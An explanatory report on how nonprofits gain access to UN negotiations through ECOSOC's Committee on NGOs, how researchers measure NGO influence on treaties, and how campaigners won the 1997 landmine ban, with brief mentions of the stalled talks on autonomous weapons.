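# How nonprofits have shaped UN negotiations on weapons and tobacco, and what that implies for advanced AI

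## How does a nonprofit get into a UN negotiation, and what may it do there?

Only states can vote on a treaty, sign it or take on its duties, but nonprofit organisations have spent decades lobbying, drafting text, gathering evidence and shaming governments around treaty talks. Campaigners pressed for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2003. They have also pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The latest round of those talks closed on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

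Whether campaigns like these could do anything about advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors) depends on how they worked, starting with how they got access to negotiations. The UN calls groups that seek access non-governmental organisations, or NGOs. The term covers business associations as well as charities, which is how tobacco industry groups have been able to use the label.

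### Consultative status

Nonprofits usually gain access through the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), an organ of 54 member states that coordinates the UN's economic and social work. Article 71 of the UN Charter allows it to consult NGOs. When the Council last rewrote its rules for doing so, SUNS (1996), a Geneva news bulletin on trade and development, noted that the Charter makes no provision for NGOs in the rest of the UN's work. Those rules, still in force, are ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), which diplomats cite as Resolution 1996/31. Its drafters deliberately gave NGOs a lower status than states outside the Council, which may participate without a vote, whereas NGOs are only consulted.

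To qualify, an organisation must have existed for at least two years and have a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution. Its aims must fit the Charter, and its members must control its policies through voting or a comparable process. Its money should come mainly from affiliates or individual members, and if it does not, the organisation must explain why. It must also declare any government funding. Before admitting a national organisation, the Council consults the government of its home country, and the organisation may reply to that government's comments. Many foundation-funded think tanks would have to explain their funding under these criteria, which also give a hostile government many grounds for questioning an applicant.

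Status comes in three grades.

| | General | Special | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| For whom | Large membership bodies active in most of ECOSOC's fields | Bodies with special competence in a few fields | Bodies that can make occasional useful contributions |
| Public meetings | May observe | May observe | May observe when the subject is in their field |
| Written statements circulated in full | Up to 2,000 words | Up to 500 words to the Council, 1,500 to its commissions | Same limits as special status, by invitation only |
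| Speaking | To the Council on recommendation; commissions may consult them | Mainly to commissions | To commissions, on request |
| Proposing agenda items | Yes | No | No |
| Report every four years | Yes | Yes | Only if asked |

Newcomers normally get special status, which also brings passes to UN premises and the chance to hold events there. The Human Rights Council is not an ECOSOC body, but it circulates written statements under the same resolution that governs this status. It circulated Centre Europe - tiers monde and IADL's *Joint written statement* (2026) on 11 February 2026, as received and only in the language of submission. The statement was number 214 in that session's series of NGO papers, so delegates may well have had a couple of hundred others to read.

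### The Committee on NGOs

ECOSOC elects nineteen states to the Committee on NGOs for four-year terms. An organisation applies by 1 June, and the Committee considers the application in New York the next year, at its regular session around January or its resumed session in May. The Committee then makes a recommendation to ECOSOC, which decides.

The chair of the May 2026 session proposed one minute for each new application and two for each deferred one, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of its opening meeting. The chair reads out a name and asks for questions or comments. If nobody speaks, the Committee recommends special status and moves on. If any member asks a question, the secretariat forwards it to the applicant and the application waits. The applicant can answer within days, but the answer goes back to the same members, who may ask another question.

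Applicants that answer the Committee's questions usually get more. On 29 May the Committee returned to applicants that had already replied, and the transcript shows that members asked every one of them a new question (United Nations, 2026). China asked the Canadian Bar Association about its participation in UN meetings in 2025, and asked the Uyghur Human Rights Project how it dealt with its budget deficit. Armenia questioned several Turkish groups during the meeting. China also asked an organisation that had applied in 2018 for the number and nationalities of its members. The chair pointed out that the application form already covers this. China's delegate replied that nearly eight years had passed and the membership might have changed.

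The Committee recommended 214 of 618 applications at its regular session and 90 of 463 at the resumed session in May. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a nonprofit, monitors the sessions in person. Its *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026) reports that 148 of 237 new applicants succeeded at the regular session (62%), against 66 of 381 deferred ones (17%). At the resumed session, according to ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026), 71 of 102 new applicants succeeded, but only 19 of 361 deferred ones (5%). Any screening would produce some gap, because screeners approve easy cases quickly and defer doubtful ones. Applicant quality is a less convincing explanation for the fall in deferred applicants' success rate from 17% to 5% in four months.

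Acceptance used to be more common. ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2021 regular session* (2021) records that the Committee recommended 432 of 855 applicants, including Mines Action Canada and the International Council of Beverages Associations. It deferred 386, closed the files of 34 that had not replied, and rejected none. The other three withdrew. By 2024 the acceptance rate had roughly halved, with 132 of 508 applicants recommended at the regular session (ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 regular session* (2024)) and 103 of 476 at the resumed session (ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024)).

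Critics say some Committee members use questions to obstruct applications. China, India and Pakistan asked almost half of the 647 questions in January 2026, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, a commentary from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, and ISHR puts their share in May above half. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which works against caste discrimination, waited 15 years while India objected, until its supporters took the case to the full Council in 2022. Maithili Pai of ISHR writes in CIVICUS Lens' *The NGO Committee must be reformed* that the Committee should consult NGOs before every session and has done so twice since 1996. New members seem unlikely to help much. In April 2026, 20 candidates stood for the 19 seats, although 81 organisations had called for a competitive election in MENA Rights Group's *UN Committee on NGOs* (2026). Pakistan leaves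 in 2027, but China and India stay. CIVICUS's own ratings class civic space in 13 of the 19 incoming members as closed or repressed. The critics are mostly NGOs with a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check the questions against the UN's webcasts.

Parts of the members' defence hold up. India's delegate told the opening meeting in May that some accredited NGOs let outsiders misuse their places. China's delegate said that NGOs must respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of member states, which goes beyond the wording of the 1996 criteria but not beyond the UN Charter, which the criteria invoke. Britain complains about the delays, but it also asks pointed and necessary questions, such as how a Hong Kong applicant could be a nonprofit when the public registry lists it as a private company limited by shares.

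### Losing status

ECOSOC can suspend an organisation for up to three years, or withdraw its status, if it engages in a pattern of acts against the Charter's principles (including "politically motivated acts" against member states), receives money from international crime, or makes no useful contribution for three years. The organisation has a right to written reasons and a chance to respond.

On 26 January 2026, Algeria accused Il Cenacolo, an Italian group, of making politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council, and CIRAC, a Geneva group concerned with the African human rights charter, of selling UN grounds passes. Four days later the Committee voted 11 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend withdrawing Il Cenacolo's status and suspending CIRAC's for a year. Switzerland's *Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment* (2026) records the objection of 36 states that neither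 group had received clear written reasons. CIVICUS Lens called the move unprecedented, but the Swiss text describes it as the first use of these measures since 2021. At ECOSOC's meeting on 10 June, Algeria's delegate replied that four days was the standard window and that none of the states voting against had sought clarification in that time, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

Far more organisations lose their status over paperwork than over politics. Under a 2008 rule, an NGO that fails to file its four-yearly report faces suspension and then withdrawal of its status. Servare et Manere (2026), an accredited nonprofit, describes the rule in a note on its own filing. The Committee's closing tally in May listed 340 suspensions and 148 withdrawals.

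### Other doors

On the day it adopted the 1996 resolution, ECOSOC (1996) recommended that the General Assembly examine NGO participation in all areas of the UN's work. No general rule resulted, so each negotiation still sets its own terms.

The 1996 resolution sets the default rules for conferences that the UN convenes. Organisations with consultative status are admitted "as a rule". Others apply to the conference secretariat, governments have fourteen days to comment, and the preparatory committee, where states prepare for the conference, decides. If it has not decided within 24 hours, the applicant gets interim accreditation, so delay helps applicants, unlike in the Committee on NGOs, where it hurts them. The General Assembly can set different rules. For the talks that led to the 2024 cybercrime convention, it put groups without consultative status on a list to which governments could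 object. Because the rules can vary, NGOs start arguing about access early. When the preparatory committee for a treaty on crimes against humanity met in January 2026, 160 organisations and 228 individuals called for NGOs to be admitted with or without consultative status, according to LRWC (2026), a Canadian lawyers' group that joined the appeal.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, has hosted the talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 under its own rules of procedure. NGOs register with the meeting's secretariat and do not need ECOSOC status. They may attend public meetings and hand out papers at their own expense, and chairs have customarily let them speak after governments. This custom gives NGOs little protection because the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia disputed the place of observers there in November 2026.

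The WHO's Executive Board can admit an NGO, an international business association or a philanthropic foundation into "official relations" after at least two years of documented work with the WHO, on the basis of a joint three-year plan that the Board later reviews. Admitted organisations can attend the World Health Assembly and other governing meetings without a vote, and the chair may invite them to make a statement. The WHO refuses to engage with the tobacco and arms industries, an exclusion that ECOSOC's criteria do not contain. Official relations suit medical federations and large health charities, but offer little to a new campaign that has a demand but no record of work with the WHO.

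Governments can also hold a diplomatic conference outside the UN, as the sponsors of the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions did. The hosts then decide whom to invite and propose the rules, so nonprofits don't need the approval of the Committee on NGOs. Each conference admitted the main campaign coalition as an observer with the right to speak.

### Inside the room, and out of it

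Observers have few formal rights in any forum. At a UN conference, an accredited NGO may speak briefly if the chair and the body agree, but under the 1996 resolution its participation "does not entail a negotiating role". Its written papers do not normally become official documents. Campaigners still make statements, partly for the record and partly for the press, but they do most of their persuading elsewhere.

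NGOs hold side events, typically lunchtime panels in the same building, where a delegate can hear a surgeon or a survivor for an hour instead of three minutes. They talk to diplomats in corridors and cafés, tell them other governments' positions, and give small delegations legal and technical advice that their own ministries cannot provide. Only states can formally propose text, so an NGO that wants a clause in a treaty drafts it and finds a sympathetic government to present it as its own. This is effective, but it makes the NGO's contribution hard to trace afterwards.

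Some governments put an NGO expert on their national delegation. The expert gets a delegate's badge and can enter closed meetings, but works under the government's instructions and may have to keep what happens in those meetings confidential.

The badge matters because observers have a right to attend only public meetings. When talks get difficult, chairs move them into "informals", small drafting groups or meetings of key delegations, where the rules allow them to exclude observers. States often negotiate the binding text in these sessions, so a campaign with no allies in the room learns the outcome only when everyone else does.

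### From mandate to treaty

A treaty starts with a mandate, a decision by a body of states to negotiate on a set subject and often by a set deadline. A mandate to "discuss" or "consider" an issue can lead to years of talks without committing anyone to a treaty. Once they have a mandate to negotiate, states work on a draft from the chair or a group of sponsors, usually over several sessions. Adoption settles the final text but binds no one. A state that signs the treaty signals that it intends to join and, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, generally after its national parliament approves. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The Mine Ban Treaty and the FCTC each needed 40 ratifications, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions needed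 30.

Before there is a mandate to negotiate, nonprofits try to get the subject onto an agenda. During the talks, they fight over definitions and exceptions. After adoption, they campaign in national capitals, where ECOSOC status doesn't help them but winning a parliamentary vote may matter a lot.

### Consensus and votes

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty conference adopts its text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The WHO's constitution also requires two thirds to adopt a convention. The CCW and many other arms control bodies work by consensus, so a decision passes if no state formally objects.

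A decision can pass by consensus even if some states disagree with it, as long as none formally objects. In April 2026, as Fox News (2026) reported, the US representative said that the United States "disassociates from consensus" on two ECOSOC decisions about committee roles, one of them for Iran, and the decisions went through. The two NGOs' cases ended similarly in June. After 36 states put their concerns on record, the president asked for objections, nobody raised one, and Algeria welcomed a decision by consensus. Algeria's delegate had defended the Committee's earlier 11 to 4 vote, saying that voting ensures "no member holds veto power". The choice between voting and consensus is also central to treaty campaigns, because campaigners can win a vote with a large enough majority despite determined opposition, while one government willing to stand alone can block a decision by consensus.

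The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was put to both consensus and a vote within a week. In late March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which votes, and on 2 April it passed by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. None of the three objectors has joined the treaty.

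## How can anyone tell whether a nonprofit changed the outcome?

Campaigners lobbied for the Arms Trade Treaty for about ten years before the General Assembly adopted it with 154 votes in favour. They could fairly count those votes as a success, but nobody knows how many of the governments would have voted the same way without them. An organisation's influence is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without it. Researchers cannot rerun a negotiation without the organisation, so they have to infer its influence from what they can observe, and much of that is only loosely related to influence.

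The easiest things to count are the sessions an NGO attended, the statements it read out and the lunchtime panels it held, but it could have done all of this without changing any delegate's position. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study environmental groups and compliance with climate agreements, complain that research on NGO influence has often confused influence with access, activities or resources.

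Whether an NGO got what it wanted is a clue to its influence, but it can mislead. A treaty may contain everything an NGO asked for because governments wanted the same things anyway. An NGO may also have had a lot of influence on a treaty it dislikes, if it stopped its opponents from making the text even weaker. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) separates influence from "goal attainment" for both reasons.

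Claims of credit are even weaker evidence. NGOs that depend on donations have a reason to exaggerate their role in a success, while a business association may prefer to hide its role to avoid provoking its opponents. Diplomats aren't neutral witnesses either, since a delegate who presented an NGO's clause as the government's own may not want to admit it to an interviewer ten years later.

### Tracing a negotiation

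Most of what scholars know about NGOs and treaties comes from case studies. The main technique is process tracing, in which a researcher uses drafts, meeting records and interviews to reconstruct, step by step, how a campaigner's demand was adopted into a treaty or left out.

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed a framework to make studies of different treaties comparable by having researchers look for the same kinds of evidence. They define an NGO as having influence when it intentionally communicates something to negotiators and the negotiators then behave differently than they otherwise would have. A researcher therefore needs evidence of both the message and the change in behavior.

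Researchers can establish what an NGO told negotiators from position papers, meeting records and the recollections of people who were there. To find out what changed, they look first at who put the issue on the agenda, what terms delegates used to discuss it and whether key states shifted position. They then compare the NGO's demands with the final text. To test whether the NGO's message led to the change, they use process tracing to check for an unbroken causal chain between the two, and counterfactual analysis to ask whether other causes would have produced the same result without the NGO. Betsill and Corell want researchers to use several types of data and sources, so that an NGO's account of its own success is checked against a delegate's.

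Their edited book *NGO Diplomacy* (2008) turns the results into grades. Influence is low if NGOs took part without affecting either the talks or the text, moderate if they affected the talks but not the text, and high if they affected both. The contributors apply the framework to a range of environmental negotiations, and the editors then look for what explains the differences in influence, such as how well NGOs coordinated their strategy and how much access they had.

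Suppose an NGO circulates a definition in March, a friendly delegation proposes nearly the same words in June, and a member of that delegation later confirms that they came from the NGO. This is strong evidence that the NGO supplied the wording. It is much weaker evidence that the treaty would otherwise have lacked such a definition, because the delegation's own lawyers might have written something similar. The case for influence is stronger if the delegation had defended a different definition in January, and stronger still if governments with similar interests but no contact with the NGO kept supporting the old one.

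Whether a campaign worked also depends on the date and the outcome being considered. An NGO may have brought forward by five years a treaty that governments would eventually have made without it. It then had no effect on whether the treaty exists today, but it made a large difference to anyone the treaty protected in those five years. Similarly, an NGO may have no effect on whether there is a treaty but a large one on how strict it is.

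The method misses influence that left no trace. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, describe how human rights advocates have turned from lobbying diplomats to working with the independent experts who interpret UN human rights treaties, often through personal relationships that began before the experts took office. Hall and colleagues say that such informal work is a challenge for researchers' methods. It probably also skews the results of case studies, since public campaigns leave records that make them much easier to trace than private advice.

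### Asking the NGOs themselves

We can learn a lot about one campaign from a case study, but not much about what usually works. So Tallberg and his co-authors drew a random sample of 900 NGOs that were active in the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. Between December 2011 and July 2012 they collected 423 completed questionnaires, 223 of them through telephone interviews about the UN. Some of the respondents were business associations.

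One survey targeted the person in each organisation who knew most about its international work. Respondents rated their organisation's overall impact on policy making, in the body it dealt with most, from 1 (no impact at all) to 10 (extremely high impact). The ratings were fairly modest, with about 55% of the NGOs at the UN, about 75% of those at UNEP and 47% of those at the three regional organisations giving themselves 5 or less.

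Respondents also reported how often they supplied expertise or information about the people affected by a policy, worked with other organisations, and tried to mobilise the public through the media, campaigns and protests. They also reported how many opportunities they had to take part and how many staff they employed. The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how much the ratings differ between NGOs that differ in one respect but are alike in the others. The UN analysis used the 173 NGOs that had answered all the relevant questions. The last column of the table below shows each estimate multiplied by the length of its scale.

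| What the NGO reported | Scale | Points of influence per step (standard error) | From bottom to top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providing information | 0–6 | 0.38 (0.11) | +2.3 |
| Access | 0–3 | 0.52 (0.15) | +1.6 |
| Working with for-profit organisations | 0–3 | 0.38 (0.18) | +1.1 |
| Working with other nonprofits | 0–3 | 0.22 (0.21) | +0.7 |
| Mobilising the public | 0–9 | 0.03 (0.06) | +0.3 |
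| Number of staff | 1–7 | −0.07 (0.08) | −0.4 |

Only the first three estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the third weakens when the analysis also controls for the issues an NGO works on. An NGO with many opportunities for access rated its influence about 1.6 points higher than an otherwise similar one with none. NGOs that took part in formulating policy or making decisions also rated their influence higher than those that did not.

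Tallberg and colleagues explain these results as a trade. UN bodies need information that they cannot easily produce, and NGOs need access, so officials give it to those that bring something useful. Officials know the information is slanted but accept some bias because the work is free. The 19 diplomats and UN officials the researchers interviewed mostly agreed, and 87% stressed expertise, information about affected groups and informal contacts. A French diplomat said that a loud message was useless unless it could fit into the diplomatic process. Access was also the most consistent predictor of influence at the other four organisations. If access matters this much, the Committee on NGOs can reduce an organisation's influence by asking it more questions, which delays its accreditation.

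The survey's great advantage is that it includes NGOs that nobody would write a book about. But it measures what NGOs believe about their own impact, and the paper calls for research that uses objective measures instead. The paper does test for some kinds of bias. NGOs that depend on membership fees, which might overstate their impact, did not rate themselves significantly higher than others. For-profit groups, which might understate theirs to look harmless, did not rate themselves lower. The interviewed officials also saw no systematic difference between these types, and studies of the Danish parliament and the US Congress have found that lobbyists' ratings of themselves agree fairly well with other measures.

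These checks would catch one type of NGO exaggerating more than another. They would miss exaggeration common to all NGOs, but that wouldn't matter much for the comparisons in the table. A more serious problem is that the same person rated an organisation's access, activities and impact. Someone with a favourable view of the organisation's work will tend to rate all three highly, and this alone would make access appear to produce influence.

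The questionnaire also surveyed each NGO only once, so it cannot show whether access brings influence or officials give more access to NGOs that are already influential. A further analysis found the data compatible with a path from information to access to influence, but data from a single point in time do not rule out the opposite direction. To test the direction, researchers would need to follow the same NGOs over several years, or find a case in which access changed for reasons unrelated to the NGOs themselves.

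Public mobilisation may still help NGOs, even though its estimated effect is close to zero. The standard error leaves room for a gain of up to about 1.3 points between NGOs that never campaign publicly and those that do so constantly, which is not far short of the estimate for access. At the three regional organisations the estimate was negative, and Tallberg and colleagues suggest that NGOs go public there when they cannot get a hearing inside. If they are right, the same may happen at the UN, and the average could hide a real benefit from campaigning because the NGOs that campaign hardest often start from the weakest position.

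Finally, the questions concerned ordinary policy making, and treaty campaigns are rare. An NGO that helps to win one treaty in twenty years might accurately report a low impact in most of those years. The UN questionnaire also covered only the organisation's central bodies, whereas governments made the landmine and cluster munitions treaties at conferences outside the UN. The study suggests that public opinion counts for little in international organisations partly because many of their officials never face voters. A treaty campaign can bypass those officials and appeal to ministers who do. The survey is good evidence about everyday lobbying at the UN, but weaker evidence about how campaigners win a ban.

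### The causes that never became campaigns

Both approaches start with organisations that are already working on an issue. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked why campaigners take up some causes and ignore others. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), she observes that campaigns had led to bans on several weapons since the early 1990s, but campaigners had ignored at least as many comparable weapons. She compares landmines and blinding lasers, which were already subject to international norms, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which at the time had no serious prospect of such norms.

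Her explanation is that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. A small group of activists can raise an issue for years, but other NGOs tend to wait until one of these organisations adopts it. If none does, governments may never hear of the issue. NGOs therefore exert an important part of their influence well before any negotiation, when the staff of a large organisation meet to decide what to work on next year.

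Autonomous weapons, one of the neglected causes Carpenter identified, soon provided a test of her argument. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* recounts that the activists behind the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been calling attention to the issue since 2004, and that other campaigners had virtually ignored these activists. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, one of the best-known NGOs in the field, took up the issue. By April 2013 a coalition of NGOs was launching a campaign for a ban outside the British Parliament. The sequence fits Carpenter's argument well, but the technology was also advancing, and Human Rights Watch may have been responding to that.

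Gatekeeping, in which leading NGOs choose which causes to take up, makes it harder to learn from successful campaigns. Suppose these NGOs consider ten causes, and governments would eventually have acted on four of them without any campaign. If the NGOs judge the politics well and adopt exactly those four, every campaign will end in a treaty, but none will have made a difference. Real NGOs can't predict this well, but they have limited money and a reputation to protect, so they have reasons to prefer causes that look winnable. A high success rate among famous campaigns therefore partly reflects which causes the NGOs chose.

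Comparing adopted causes with neglected ones, as Carpenter does, is only a partial remedy, because a leading NGO may turn down a cause for the same reason that governments would. For example, the evidence of harm from depleted uranium is much more contested than the evidence of harm from landmines. Four weapons are too few to separate the effect of an NGO's support from the effect of whatever led it to give that support.

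Hall and colleagues point out that until recently their discipline largely ignored illiberal groups, such as those that campaign internationally against reproductive rights. One of these, CitizenGo, has 18 million members and copies the methods of progressive online campaigners. Leaving out such groups underrepresents NGOs that block a treaty or keep a clause out of one. These NGOs change the outcome as much as those that win a treaty, but few people write case studies of something that did not happen.

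### Are governments using the NGOs?

The methods described so far are for measuring how NGOs change what governments do. Some scholars think much of the causation runs the other way, and governments admit and fund NGOs because doing so serves the governments' own interests.

Governments certainly control how much access outsiders get. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) examined the formal rules of 298 bodies in 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. It scored each body on how much it let outsiders do, how many of them it admitted, whether their access was permanent, and how firmly the rules protected it. Access grew strongly after 1990. Bodies were more open where they needed outsiders' expertise or services and where more of their member states were democracies, and more closed where governments worried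 about sovereignty. Human rights bodies were the most open in 2010, finance and security bodies were the least open, and 86 bodies admitted no outsiders.

This complicates the survey's main finding that NGOs report more influence where they have more access. Governments give access most freely where they want help, so some of the reported influence may consist of helping governments that had already made up their minds. Governments also tend to give nonprofits the least access on the subjects where nonprofits might most want to change policy, including weapons.

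In doctoral research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Andrew McWard argues that when the United States loses control of an international organisation, it changes the rules to let NGOs in, because they supply it with information and weaken other governments' hold. His main case is the World Bank. By 1981 the United States had voted against 112 loans on human rights grounds, and the Bank's boards had approved every one. That year the Bank adopted its first formal procedure for working with NGOs. The timing supports his argument but does not prove that American officials wanted the change for the reasons he gives. The United States has also been selective in supporting NGO access. In the 1990s it led the opposition to admitting NGOs to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

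Even in this account, an NGO can serve a powerful government's purposes and still change a decision. When the Bank's executive directors considered funding for dams in Brazil in 1986, Oxfam and the Environmental Defense Fund gave them information on the likely environmental damage, and several directors cited it as their reason for refusing.

In *State Support*, Marten and Smith (2017) make a similar argument about the tobacco treaty. In the 1990s, they write, states funded and directed the WHO to help create the alliance that coordinated NGOs during the negotiations. They describe a "legitimacy loop", in which governments give NGOs standing and gain moral authority from them, and conclude that success requires state support. Their article is a short commentary with no new data, but the basic point is hard to dispute, since only states can adopt a treaty.

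The NGOs may still have been necessary. Marten and Smith say that governments backed them because NGOs "could take approaches states could not", and used them to shift the positions of other states. That strategy makes sense only if NGOs can shift positions. But a government that sponsored a treaty from the start is poor evidence of NGO influence, because it may have recruited the campaign rather than been recruited by it. Better evidence comes from governments that were sceptical at first, did not help fund the campaign, and changed their minds after it reached them.

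Many governments evidently do not consider NGOs harmless. According to Hall and colleagues, 130 countries have restricted NGOs' access to foreign funding. Most of these laws probably target domestic critics rather than lobbyists in Geneva or New York, but they also affect who can afford to go there.

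## How did campaigners get a landmine ban in 1997?

Anti-personnel mines are small explosives laid on or just under the ground that go off when someone steps on them or comes close. Many stay live long after a war ends. A protocol to the CCW had restricted their use since 1980, but after fifteen years only 52 states had ratified it. According to Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, every government still regarded the mines as legal in 1994. In December 1997 more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning them outright. Rutherford, himself a campaigner, credits NGOs with much of this change. He was injured by a mine in Somalia in 1993, testified to the US Senate the next year, and later co-founded the Landmine Survivors Network.

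### From six organisations to a weak protocol

In 1991 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico International, a German medical charity, decided to form a coalition against mines. They launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992 with four others: Handicap International from France, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights from the United States. None of the six was particularly large, wealthy or well known, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger*. But several fitted artificial limbs, cleared mines or documented abuses in war, so they had seen the damage firsthand.

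The coalition had no secretariat or central office, and its members chose their own methods, according to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website. It was also not legally registered anywhere, so when the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, the coalition had to wait nearly a year for its half of the money (Carnegie Endowment, 2000). The ICBL could therefore not have met ECOSOC's criteria for consultative status in its own name.

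The campaign made its first gains with national governments. In 1992 Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont, worked with the veterans' foundation and Human Rights Watch on an amendment that stopped US exports of mines. In 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it for three years. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. France stopped its exports and asked for a conference to review the CCW, according to the timeline of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017).

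The review conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol that tightened the rules without banning the weapon. More than 40 states supported a ban by then, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), but the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia, India, China and the United States said they still needed mines. The protocol also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a government could claim that a mine had some other main purpose. Maslen and Herby both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which, unlike an ordinary NGO, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect war victims.

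During the talks, the ICBL gave reporters a "good guy" list of states that favoured a ban. The list put pressure on the governments missing from it and showed that there might be enough willing governments to make a treaty without them.

### Turning mines into a humanitarian question

Armies knew what mines did in battle, but aid workers and deminers had evidence about what happened afterwards that governments could not easily produce themselves. Surgeons in ICRC hospitals used 103 units of blood for every 100 mine injuries, compared with 45 for every 100 wounded patients overall. A 1991 study counted more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million people. Deminers could also explain why clearing the mines was not enough. Patrick Blagden, a UN demining expert, estimated one accident for every 1,000 to 2,000 mines destroyed, so a fifty-fold increase in manual clearance would kill or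 injure about 2,000 deminers a year.

Some of the campaign's other numbers were badly wrong. An early estimate of 35 million mines in Afghanistan was later cut to 10 million, but even that would have required Soviet forces to lay about 3,000 a day for nine years. A Red Cross deminer said the figure for Angola implied four jumbo jets full of mines landing every day for 20 years. Rutherford, though sympathetic to the campaign, says journalists and officials repeated such figures without checking them, and hardly anyone questioned them until the months before the signing. By then it was too late to take the issue off the agenda. The exaggeration probably helped the campaign and may have done little damage afterwards, because the injuries were real however many mines were in the ground.

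Campaigners also got mines treated as a humanitarian issue instead of a security one. In January 1991 the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children described mine survivors in Cambodian refugee camps to the US Senate and called for a ban. Rutherford believes this was the first time anyone in the United States had publicly treated mines this way. Defence ministries dominate security questions, so the change gave more say to doctors, refugee agencies, churches and development ministers, who can speak with authority on humanitarian ones.

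Campaigners based their legal argument for a ban on a rule that governments had already accepted, which makes an attack illegal if it causes excessive harm to civilians compared with its military advantage. They said that mines failed this test as a class, and that no commander could apply it to a weapon that might explode years later. They also called mines indiscriminate, which was easier to dispute. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that shells and bombs cannot tell a child from a soldier either, but he conceded that mines, unlike other weapons, go on causing casualties long after a war.

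The ICBL argued that the limited military usefulness of mines did not justify the harm they caused. Denying that mines were ever useful would have turned the debate to battlefield tactics, where generals have the advantage, so the ICBL let soldiers make the military case against mines. In March 1996 the ICRC published a study that reached the same conclusion, and more than ten military leaders from nine countries endorsed the study. On 3 April the veterans' foundation ran a full-page letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*. Fifteen retired military leaders signed it, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had strongly influenced his government's own ban.

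Landmine survivors made the humanitarian argument hard to avoid. The ICBL and the ICRC brought them to conferences and featured them in publications, and several testified at Leahy's Senate hearing in May 1994, which the Pentagon declined to attend. Officials can dispute an estimate of mines in the ground much more easily than they can defend the weapon to an amputee. Rutherford observes that opponents of a ban usually expressed sympathy for the victims and then argued for keeping the mines, which made their position sound incoherent.

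### Canada's invitation

As the CCW review closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states. Canadian NGOs, working together as Mines Action Canada, had found little common ground with officials when they first met. They kept using the meetings to explain the humanitarian problem. They also organised letters to the government, set up a toll-free information line and recruited celebrities such as the singer Bruce Cockburn. By 1995 the government was including Mines Action Canada's representatives in its delegation to the CCW talks.

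The conference took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Only about 50 had publicly supported one, and the invitation surprised the governments in the room. The ICBL, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General backed it immediately. The negotiation that followed became known as the Ottawa Process.

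Axworthy's deadline gave opponents little time to organise an alternative. In December the General Assembly voted 157 to 0, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to conclude a ban "as soon as possible", without setting a date. Some governments wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating body in Geneva, but it also works by consensus, and in 1997 Mexico blocked an attempt to put landmines on its agenda.

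A core group of governments from several regions divided the work. Austria wrote the draft treaty and hosted a meeting on it in Vienna in February 1997. Germany hosted a meeting on verification in Bonn in April, Belgium hosted a political conference in Brussels in June, and Norway hosted the final negotiation in Oslo in September. The ICBL took part in several of these meetings and organised its own conferences in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America to win over more governments and prepare recommendations for the drafters. South Africa banned mines just before the ICBL's conference in Mozambique in February 1997, and many other African states then joined the process.

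Changes to the draft treaty show what campaigners gained and lost. The first Austrian text kept the word "primarily" in its definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC and the ICBL called for its removal in Vienna, where opinion was about evenly divided, and the second draft, issued on 14 March, left it out. The timing fits Betsill and Corell's test for influence, although several of the most active governments were coming to the same view. The change came with an exemption for anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that set them off when someone tampers with them. The ICBL also wanted the treaty to apply explicitly to armed groups as well as states, but the second draft dropped the article that might have done this, and nobody restored it.

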